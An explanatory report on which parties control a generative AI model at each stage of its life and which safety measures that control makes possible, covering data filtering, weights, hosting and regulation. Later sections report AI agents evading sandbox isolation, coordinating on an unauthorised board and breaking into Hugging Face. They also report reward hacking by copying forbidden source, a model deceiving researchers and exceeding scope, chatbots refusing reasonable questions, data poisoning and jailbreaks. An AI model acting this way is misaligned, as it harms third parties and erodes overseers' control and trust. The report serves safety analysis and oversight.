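# Who controls a generative AI model from pre-training to deployment, and which safety measures that control allows

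## The stages of a generative model's life and who takes part in them

A generative AI model is a computer program that produces text, images, audio or video on request, using patterns learned from a very large number of examples. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known kind. What a model has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Large language models can have up to a trillion weights, according to *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a security guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

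For many generative models, one company trains the model, a second runs it on its own computers, and a third builds it into the product people use. University researchers study the model, and governments test it, buy it and write rules for it. Each party can see, change or stop only some things, so a safety measure available to one may not be available to another.

### From training data to a working product

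The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides a model's life into six stages. In the first, the data stage, developers and data workers collect text, pictures and other material, much of it from across the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some of the harmful or private content. They pass the resulting dataset to the next stage, ideally with a record of where the data came from.

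Pre-training is the first and largest training run. Training software runs the model on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", a set of weights that holds broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to a purpose.

In post-training, the same developer trains the base model further to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Staff may train it on examples of good answers. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can check as correct, and penalises the rest. Developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. The result is another set of weights, which produces different behaviour from the base model's.

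Before anyone can use a model, a party called the host has to load its weights onto computers and run them. Someone also has to build a usable product around the model. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Developers can make a model available in two ways. With hosted access, customers send requests through an app or a programming interface (API) and receive answers, while the weights stay on the host's computers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

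Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset. Developers do some of it themselves during post-training, but it matters most for control when outsiders do it, as when the makers of Meditron adapted Meta's Llama model to medicine. Building a leading system from scratch takes hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Fine-tuning costs far less, and some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples generated by a stronger model. This largely explains why few companies pre-train leading models and many more adapt them.

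In the last stage, people use the model, and developers collect complaints, ratings and performance figures and train on some of them. Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* that a hostile user can exploit this loop, since feedback planted in a finished product can end up in the next round of training data. The order of the stages also varies, as some models never undergo outside fine-tuning and others go through it repeatedly.

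### Industry, government, academia and users

Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024) separates four kinds of company: those that train models, those that fine-tune them, those that host them and those that build applications. This section calls them developers, adapters, hosts and application builders. *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), a study for the same organisation, lists suppliers to these companies, including Nvidia and Amazon Web Services for computing, and Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages) and Scale AI for data. The study puts "model hubs" and hosting services in a single category, but the difference matters for safety because every request passes through the machines of a host that runs the model, while a hub that only stores files for download receives none.

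One organisation often holds several of these roles. Srikumar and colleagues map Meta to three: developer of Llama 3, builder of a chat website, and owner of Facebook, where people share what the models produce. For closed models, they see a trend towards single companies that supply everything from the computing to the finished product. Such a company controls all of these stages, so it can enforce a safeguard more directly than separate firms could, but outsiders can see less of what it does.

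Government acts as rule-maker, tester and customer. In March 2023 the Italian data protection authority temporarily prohibited the use of ChatGPT (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, developers of "high-risk" systems may submit them to a national authority for testing. Public bodies also want to use generative AI in their own work, and Alt and colleagues wrote their guide for authorities as well as companies that are considering doing so.

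Academics mostly take no part in these stages, and they depend on the developer for access to study a closed model. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) describes developers that offer researchers subsidised API access. It also describes how developers enforcing their terms of service can suspend or close the accounts of people running safety tests. Few developers give those people an adequate way to appeal.

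Users range from a person with a question to a bank with compliance duties. According to Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a large business customer can put real pressure on its suppliers, while individuals have influence mainly in large numbers. An AI system may also affect people who had no part in running it, such as a bank's customers. Reed and colleagues call such a person the recipient.

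### Owning, holding, controlling and answering for a model

People often say that a company "has" a model, and the word can mean four different things.

Ownership means holding whatever intellectual property rights the law recognises in the code and the weights, and the power to license them. Possession means having a copy of the weights. Control means being able to stop the model or change its behaviour. Legal responsibility means having to answer for harm the model causes, under rules that differ from country to country.

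Developers of leading open-weight models commonly attach licences that restrict use by age, location or number of users. But whoever downloads the weights controls that copy, and the developer cannot shut it off. Srikumar and colleagues doubt that licences have much practical effect, because developers struggle to enforce them. *PRISM* (2024), a proposed safety design for open models, reports that developers of open models often set looser rules of use than developers of closed models do, and gives the difficulty of enforcement as the likely reason.

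An organisation can also possess a model's weights but have only partial control over the model. A cloud company may store a customer's weights under a contract that forbids it to access or change them. It can cut the power, but it isn't allowed to retrain the model. An application builder with hosted access holds no weights, but it can steer the model a good deal through the system prompt, the standing instructions that it puts before every user's request.

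A party can be held responsible for a system it barely understands. The Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system, which was not a generative model, that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate and that the problem was a poorly understood model. According to Reed and colleagues, the Dutch data protection authority rejected this argument on the grounds that whoever deploys such a system and acts on its output is responsible for it.

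### What each safety measure acts on

Of the four, control decides whether a safety measure is technically possible. It comes in several forms, and each makes different measures available.

| Means of control | Who usually holds it | A measure that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Training run | Developer | Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data |
| Weights | Developer; an adapter with its own copy; anyone, if the weights are open | Further training to refuse harmful requests |
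| Serving software | Host | A filter that blocks harmful requests or answers |
| Instructions | Application builder, sometimes the host | A system prompt that keeps an assistant to one subject |
| Logs | Host, application builder | Monitoring for patterns of misuse |
| Accounts | Whoever signs the users up | Suspending a customer who breaks the rules |

Measures in the first two rows produce built-in safeguards, which are part of the weights and so are included in every copy, though a later holder of the weights may be able to train them away. The other rows give external safeguards, which sit around the model and work only where the host runs them. For open models, *PRISM* favours external safeguards in the form of modules that check prompts and outputs independently of the model, on the ground that refusals instilled by training are brittle. A developer can publish such modules alongside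 its weights but cannot make others who run the model use them.

Developers increasingly combine both kinds. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update on risk management, calls this strategy defence-in-depth. It places safeguards at the training, deployment and monitoring stages so that one failure does less damage. A company that trains and hosts its own model can build safeguards at all three stages. For an open-weight model, different parties control these safeguards, and nobody can guarantee that all of them are in place.

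The working idea is that a safety measure is feasible only for someone who holds the thing it acts on. Job titles don't reliably show who that is. Srikumar and colleagues observe that a developer or hosting service that lets customers run models on its platform can monitor usage much as an application builder can, although the three sit at different points of the chain. The Italian regulator that issued the order against ChatGPT held no weights, software or accounts, so it could halt the service only because OpenAI was there to comply. If the order had targeted weights downloaded to thousands of private computers, there would have been nobody to carry it out.

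Some measures act on a model's outputs rather than on the model itself. For non-consensual intimate images, for example, Srikumar and colleagues have developers screen the training data, hosts moderate models that someone has tailored to make such images, and application builders add detection and a way to report. They also include social media platforms, which don't control the model but can limit the spread of the images because they control the posts.

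Control over the relevant part of a system is necessary but often not enough, because the party that has it must also know that something is wrong. Reed and colleagues describe how poorly knowledge is distributed along the chain. Developers know their models' failings but not how customers will use them, the firms that customise models are often smaller and less technically able, and users understand their own purposes but may never hear of defects found further up. Sometimes a party keeps what it knows secret for commercial reasons, and sometimes it does not know about the problem itself. Some risks arise only when two parties' components are combined, so neither party could have warned of them.

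The holder also needs a reason to act, but its incentives can discourage monitoring. A firm that monitors closely gathers evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors can plead that it did not know. Reed and colleagues conclude that regulated firms will naturally prefer ignorance when knowledge comes too late to prevent the harm but early enough to establish blame. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) advise an organisation to take on the risk tasks for which it has the information and the capability, could develop the capability, or is much better placed than others in the chain. This guidance is sensible, but it is voluntary and does not remove a firm's incentive to stay ignorant.

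### One wrong answer, traced back

Suppose a chain of hardware shops puts an assistant on its website. A developer trained the model and licensed a copy of the weights to a software firm, which fine-tuned that copy on records of shop conversations. A cloud company runs the fine-tuned model, and the chain wrote the system prompt. A customer asks whether two cleaning products are safe to mix, and the assistant wrongly says they are.

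The supplier of the training data could have removed bad advice about chemicals, if anyone had known which of its many pages would matter. The developer could have filtered the data before pre-training. Afterwards, repeating weeks or months of pre-training to correct one answer would be impractical, so the developer would instead use post-training to add examples in which the right reply is a warning, and then issue a new version. That would help every customer who takes the new version, but it would not change the copy that the software firm already has.

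The software firm can retrain its own copy, and it should check whether its fine-tuning caused the error. The cloud company can filter the answers or take the service down, though it probably doesn't know what the chain's customers are asking. The company that supplied the cloud company's chips can do nothing useful.

The chain can fix the mistake fastest. It can add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to give no advice on mixing chemicals, connect the assistant to the manufacturers' safety sheets, or switch it off that afternoon. It is also the most likely to hear of the mistake, because the customer will complain to the shop. The customer can distrust the answer and report it, but cannot change the assistant. A university group might find the same error across many assistants and publish it, and a regulator might order the chain to act, but someone else has to make the change.

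Who pays for the harm is a separate matter. In one case that Hopkins and colleagues cite, Air Canada argued over its liability after a chatbot gave customers wrong information about company policies.

They also describe the opposite fault, in which a retailer's chatbot refuses reasonable questions about cleaners or BB guns because the model's developer trained it to avoid such subjects. The retailer loses customers over a safeguard it did not choose. A different system prompt may help, but the developer or the adapter would have to change a refusal that is in the weights. If the chain had used hosted access instead, the developer could have updated the model to correct the advice about cleaning products for everyone at once, but an update could also have introduced a new error that the chain could not reverse.

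### How published schemes draw the chain

Researchers and agencies have described this chain many times and divide it differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into six stages, ending with monitoring and updates, so it has no separate stage for retiring a model. Hopkins and colleagues instead divide the parties into six roles: infrastructure, data, models, intermediaries, user-facing firms and users. The "intermediaries" include both firms that fine-tune a model, which changes its weights, and firms that help deploy it, which may never change them. Hopkins and colleagues treat regulators as outsiders who have so far done little to shape the chain.

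The terms also differ between sources. Alt and colleagues include among "developers" anyone who fine-tunes a model or only configures a chatbot with written instructions, so the hardware chain would count as one. Their scheme also includes the attacker, unlike the others mentioned so far. Reed and colleagues use "deployer" for the firm in the middle that adapts a model, while the EU AI Act uses it for the organisation that uses the finished system. A reader who moves between these documents has to check each time what the party does.

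Srikumar and colleagues provide the closest thing to a table of who can do what, matching 15 measures with developers, adapters, hosts and application builders. However, their table records a workshop's early consensus about who should take the lead, rather than who is able to. It also omits computing suppliers, users and governments.

Batzolis and colleagues give the most detailed scheme, with 32 stages in four layers (data, model, distribution and application). They separate steps that other schemes merge when different people could corrupt them. For instance, they separate instruction examples from preference rankings because data curators supply the former and human evaluators the latter. Of the 12 earlier schemes they compare, only those from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA and the standards body ETSI extend to decommissioning. Omitting this stage matters because old weights may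 still contain extractable data and forgotten access keys may still work.

Their most useful finding is that rules tend to shape decisions early in a model's development and call for evidence later. They took 33 provisions from the EU AI Act, a voluntary American framework and an international standard, and assigned each to a layer. Of the 11 that fall on data and model development, 10 shape decisions, such as what data to use. All 22 that fall later call for evidence instead (documents, logs, incident reports). So a company could satisfy every later requirement after making early choices that nobody outside had checked. They acknowledge that the sorting is a matter of judgement, and another analyst might move some provisions to a neighbouring layer, but a good many would have to move to undo the split.

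## Pre-training and the choices fixed before anyone else has access

Before a pre-training run begins, the developer decides what the model will learn from, how large it will be and how much computation to use. Hosts, adapters and application builders have no model to work with yet, and they later inherit these choices. A few outsiders can still influence the run, mostly because they have data or computers that the developer needs.

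### Who influences the data

Developers collect public web pages and also license some material that isn't public. OpenAI made deals for paywalled content and archives when it built GPT-4o, according to *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). A publisher with a paywall can therefore bargain over price and terms, while an author whose work is already on the open web has to rely on the law.

In the European Union, a 2019 copyright directive lets developers copy lawfully accessible works for data mining unless the rights holder has opted out, which for online works can mean a machine-readable notice. The AI Act also requires developers to have a policy for finding and respecting these opt-outs. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, points out that rights holders cannot inspect a training dataset to check whether the developer complied, and depend instead on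 a summary that the Act requires developers to publish.

The United States has no such statute for AI training. Its courts decide case by case whether training is "fair use", a defence that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), the court held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), the court rejected the defence, finding the use commercial and recognising a market for licensing training data.

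Developers can act on an objection much more easily before training than after it. When rights holders opted their images out, OpenAI computed a digital fingerprint of each one and deleted every matching copy from the GPT-4o dataset. After training, a court can award damages, but nobody has a dependable way to remove one book from the weights.

People who publish on the web can also influence a model without the developer's knowledge. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, an attacker may need only about 250 malicious documents in the training data to make a model misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. A training dataset can hold hundreds of millions of documents, so the developer may well miss the malicious ones, and parties who never see the dataset can't look for them.

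### Who influences the computing

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe in unusual detail what a small pre-training project needs. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights each to test data filtering. One run took about five days on 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the runs cost $476,000. CoreWeave, a cloud company, donated the chips they used to develop the filters. Each run used about 3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations (FLOP), roughly one three-hundredth of the amount above which the EU AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk.

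A computing supplier decides who gets chips, at what price and on what terms. It can make a project possible by donating computing time, especially for researchers who couldn't otherwise afford the training run, and it can stop a project by ending a contract. It can estimate the size of a run from the number of chips and the hours of use, but it can't tell from those figures whether the customer removed virology papers from the data. To enforce a filtering standard, it would have to put one in the contract and inspect the dataset, which many customers would probably refuse to show. A developer that owns its data centres doesn't have to meet a cloud company's terms.

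### How a multi-stage filter works

Only the developer can filter the pre-training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, notes that filtering requires large datasets, substantial computing power and access to the training pipeline.

According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers of the language model Beam removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from its training data, and planned to add detectors for individual harms later. Filtering out dangerous knowledge is harder because words such as "pathogen" also appear in school textbooks and news stories.

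O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep what they call biothreat proxy knowledge out of the training data, meaning biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Running a capable model over about 410 million documents would have cost too much, so they started with a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. They ran a simple word search for these terms, and documents with fewer than two of them, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.

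A small language model then scored the remaining documents, and the team removed those that scored above a threshold. The team had trained this classifier on about 198,000 labelled examples, including papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that it would recognise the same knowledge outside scientific journals. Building and running the whole pipeline took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the main model.

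On a test set, the word list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else. The classifier is meant to keep those unrelated documents in the training data, though it also lets through a few more target documents. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the word list flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase, or about 35 million.

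*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists further weaknesses of other filters: the internet has many languages, cultural bias affects what moderators consider harmful, and harmfulness often depends on context. The *Deep Ignorance* filter faced these problems only in part, because its web data was in English and its target was a well-defined area of science.

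### What the filtered models could and couldn't do

The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about the removed subject. They first discarded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the rest, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered models about 35%, compared with 25% for guessing. In a harder format that didn't let models compare the answers side by side, the filtered models scored roughly the same as guessing. Filtering barely changed their average score on general tests.

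They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens (words and word fragments) from papers on the removed subject, over about 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood this, whereas earlier safeguards added after pre-training had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either.

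The attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think an attacker would have more trouble getting suitable data, because the collection they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make. This may overstate the difficulty, since the papers came from PubMed, a public database, and an attacker wouldn't need to write test questions.

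Filtering also did little when the dangerous information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing the answer to each, as a search tool would. The filtered models answered these well. Adding a post-training safeguard helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A person who can find the passage could read it without a model, so the extra danger may be small for simple facts. It could be larger when the model has to combine or apply facts.

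The researchers also trained some models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn. This more aggressive intervention brought no clear benefit over filtering, and often raised the filtered models' scores on questions about the removed subject.

### Why gpt-oss gave a different result

OpenAI had less success with gpt-oss, an open-weight language model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the company reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and roughly halved the material from several biology datasets. They trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved, to stop refusing. The two models then performed about equally well on biology.

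Casper and colleagues count this as a case of ineffective filtering, but the comparison mainly tested the effect of halving the biology data and reveals little about what the hazard filters achieved. It also compared two separately built models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained models that differed only in their data. The most likely explanation for the result is that half of a large body of biology data still gives a model plenty to learn from. Wallace and colleagues offer a more hopeful reading, that an attacker might likewise gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology.

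Outsiders can't easily settle the question because developers of leading models rarely publish how much they filtered or how they checked the result. A customer who reads that a developer "filtered harmful data" can't tell whether it removed nearly all the relevant documents or only half.

### Finer filters and larger models

Deleting a whole document because of one dangerous paragraph wastes the rest. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead hid individual tokens, so a farming article that mentions a disease would lose only the passage about the disease. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show dangerous abilities.

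The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With medical tokens removed from its training data, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With whole documents removed instead, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both methods had a greater effect on larger models, and the token-filtered models scored near chance on medical exam questions.

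The best classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens, and deliberately adding even a few labelling errors made the filter noticeably less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, but this somewhat reduces the model's other abilities.

The trend may not continue for models hundreds of times larger. The larger models in this experiment needed less hostile fine-tuning, as a share of their original training computation, to recover their medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

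Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined data filtering with training against medical text. Between ordinary training steps on filtered data, they adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. For a model with one billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to bring it to the unfiltered model's level as after filtering alone. Stronger suppression reduced performance on the text the researchers wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved as models grew.

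Some developers of generative models for genetic sequences also filter their training data. Evo 2's training data leaves out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants. Fine-tuning Evo 2 on those genomes can improve some of its hazardous abilities, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), but it is unclear how much the filtering had reduced those abilities because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

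A filter that excludes a category of files can also miss the same information in another form elsewhere in the training data. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on viral genetics, evaluates AIDO.DNA, a model trained without viral sequences. The model was still highly competitive at classifying viruses. The suggested explanation is that it learned from remnants of ancient viruses in their hosts' genomes. This result concerns classification, which is much easier than designing a virus.

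### Harms that filtering doesn't prevent

Filtering seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content. These models were not consistently harder to fine-tune for harmful purposes than unfiltered ones. Some filtered models became easier to attack in certain ways after safety training.

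A plausible reason is that a precise scientific fact appears in few documents, while a model needs no rare knowledge to be rude or agree to a harmful request. A model may also need some examples of abuse to recognise it. If so, a developer should filter out instructions for enhancing a virus but keep some insults, and teach the model in post-training how to respond to them.

A related worry is that a model trained without data on a dangerous subject won't learn which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. But the model trained without medical documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. How the data is filtered therefore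 affects how well later safeguards work.

Filtering training data is even harder for computer security, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Bengio and colleagues note that strong coding ability is commercially valuable and also useful for cyberattacks. A developer that filtered out everything an attacker could use would have a worse product to sell.

### Why mistakes are costly to correct

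A developer may discover only at the end of a long training run that its data filter missed something important. Casper and colleagues warn that the developer might have to retrain the model from scratch, because knowledge is hard to remove once a model has learned it. Some techniques try to make a model "unlearn" a subject, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse their effects.

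Later parties have even fewer options, since training a copy to refuse or blocking certain answers leaves the knowledge in the weights.

Removing too much training data is easier to correct than removing too little. The developer still has the documents it filtered out and can train the model on them later, while an attacker would have to collect them. Rathi and Radford suggest using this advantage to offer the public a filtered model and trusted users a fully capable one. A developer therefore has good reason to filter too much at first if a subject is dangerous enough.

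### Protecting the weights from theft

When the run ends, the developer stores the weights, and anyone who copies them gets the product of the whole run. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with a trillion weights takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Developers can encrypt the files, restrict which employees and programs may read them, and limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. If a cloud company stores the weights, the same precautions need to cover its staff and systems.

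Bengio and colleagues write that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported stronger security measures for new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons.

If someone steals a model's weights, the developer's filters, logs and account checks no longer apply to that copy, just as they wouldn't apply to a published one. Only the safeguards in the weights remain, so even a company that never intends to release its weights has a reason to filter its pre-training data.

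## Post-training and use inside the developer before release

Pre-training gives the developer a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer or add more questions, since both patterns are common on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, and the developer decides what kind of assistant it will be.

### From a written specification to trained behaviour

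Developers of leading assistants write down how they want a model to behave, including which requests it should refuse, how it should express doubt, and whose instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI calls this document its Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Both companies publish these documents, so anyone can criticise them, but the companies decide what to change.

A specification has no effect until training puts it into the weights. The developer first trains the model on example answers from staff and contractors. Raters then score or compare several of the model's answers to the same request. People can't rate millions of answers, so the developer usually trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the original model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. An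 AI model can also rate answers by comparing them with written principles.

Raters influence the finished model without holding its weights. Batzolis and colleagues treat them as insiders who could corrupt the ratings on purpose. Honest mistakes are probably more common. If raters tend to prefer confident answers, the model will learn to sound confident even when it is wrong. Some developers now give raters AI tools that help them find errors in an answer.

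Developers also collect attacks on the model and train it to resist them, with partial success. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, one crowd-sourced study found over 60,000 attacks that worked. Attackers who had ten attempts still succeeded about half the time against models released up to July 2025.

A reward also covers only what the developer thought to check, so training can accidentally reward cheating even when the developer's specification forbids it. OpenAI gives an example from its own training in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident (described below). It asked an agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task) to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. Because the copy matched, the agent received its reward, and training strengthened the behavior.

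Anyone can compare a released assistant's answers with the published specification, but only the developer can see the ratings, the rewards and the record of what the model did during training. OpenAI found this kind of cheating by searching millions of records from training and testing. An outsider might notice that a model cheats, but couldn't trace the cheating to the reward that caused it.

### How developers use models before release

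A model can do a lot of work before any customer sees it. During reinforcement learning, it may run programs and search for files. Staff test it, and some of them use it to write code. Developers also build research models that they never plan to release.

At this stage the developer builds, hosts, uses and monitors the model. It can limit the model's tools and network access, read its reasoning and actions, pause a run, secure the weights or cancel a release. Nobody else can use these measures unless the developer gives them access.

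A model in internal use may have fewer safeguards than the same model on sale. Testers switch off the filters that normally block cyberattacks so they can measure the most a model can do in one. This is reasonable, but it leaves isolation and monitoring as the only safeguards. OpenAI later repeated its cybersecurity test with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to break into systems outside the test fell more than a hundredfold.

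Isolation is also harder to maintain as models become more persistent. OpenAI describes an internally tested model that often looked for ways around the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off computer environment it worked in. Earlier models had stopped at those limits and returned to the user.

### The Hugging Face incident

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the testing organisation METR carried out with Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents ran on a research model that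 OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now a public product.

OpenAI's technical report and its accompanying post give these dates.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team | An agent was using a message board, and there had been unauthorised internet access | The leaders who handled the July alert were still unaware of the board |
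| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | An alert led them to the cybersecurity test and its message board | Advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Someone or something had taken administrator control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline and rebuilt it; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | The public | Hugging Face had suffered a security incident | OpenAI asked Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
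| 19 July | OpenAI's security staff | An alert showed unusual account activity linked to the test | Began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Their evidence matched | OpenAI blocked the test altogether |
| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's agents were involved | |

Only OpenAI could stop the agents, and it had at least three chances to do so before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The alert on 27 June is the most revealing because the monitoring worked and staff correctly traced the activity to the test, but they judged that they didn't need to stop the run, although they could have.

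Hugging Face couldn't reach the agents, but it could replace stolen credentials and repair its own servers. It also discovered the break-in before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's records contained the name of an OpenAI server, and OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had saved. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

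On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the internal service's software, about one flaw so that JFrog could work on a repair. JFrog couldn't see what OpenAI's agents were doing. Governments, outside researchers and OpenAI's customers couldn't see any of the test.

OpenAI took longer to stop all use of the research model's family than to stop the test. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using these models was shut down and the weights were locked, but on 29 July they found and shut down another version. Even a developer with full control needs an accurate list of which models are running and where.

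According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these tests. It estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this investigation, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar problem. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

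OpenAI now requires responders to pause the activity if they receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody responds. These changes address the mistake of 27 June more directly than better detection would.

### Pauses in training and a cancelled release

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could execute code. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI said the cost and the delay to its research were great.

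OpenAI paused training again in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after the company disclosed more incidents, in which agents searching federal websites over the summer had gone beyond their instructions. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) instead attributes the pause to a research model that used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. If that account is correct, isolation failed again within weeks of OpenAI publishing its plan to strengthen it, though this time the company contained the incident.

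During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, and announced the restart on 23 October. Outsiders therefore had no opportunity to question whether the new safeguards were good enough before training resumed.

OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI described the problems more mildly, saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior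 Release* (2026).

On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The company can run both models on the same tests to see whether the problem has gone away, but customers can't, because they have only the newer one.

Cancelling a release keeps a faulty model away from every customer, but the developer still has the weights and can go on using them internally. OpenAI went further with the research model from the July incident by deactivating it, encrypting it and cutting off its own researchers' access.

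Anthropic has had similar problems. According to Bloomberg, both companies have reported that test versions of their models accessed outside platforms, and the heads of both have called for slower development.

### Who should be able to see inside

The best argument for leaving this stage to developers is that they can act quickly. In July the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrator access across several clusters. Staff with access to the run can stop it in minutes, whereas a regulator would first need to learn of the problem and understand it, so requiring outside permission for an emergency stop would be a mistake.

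Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. The records of the July incident contained working credentials and descriptions of unrepaired flaws, so publishing them immediately would have helped other attackers. They also contained commercially valuable details of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI let METR quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning word for word.

Developers also have the advantage of expertise. METR's team talked to nine OpenAI researchers to understand the incident and the data. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to use AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. An outside investigator with less help from the developer would have done worse.

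However, the July incident is also strong evidence against relying on the developer alone. OpenAI had the access, the staff and several warnings, but it did not learn what its agents had done until about a week after the break-in. Some of the harm also fell on organisations that had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. OpenAI has now informed more than 100 such organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

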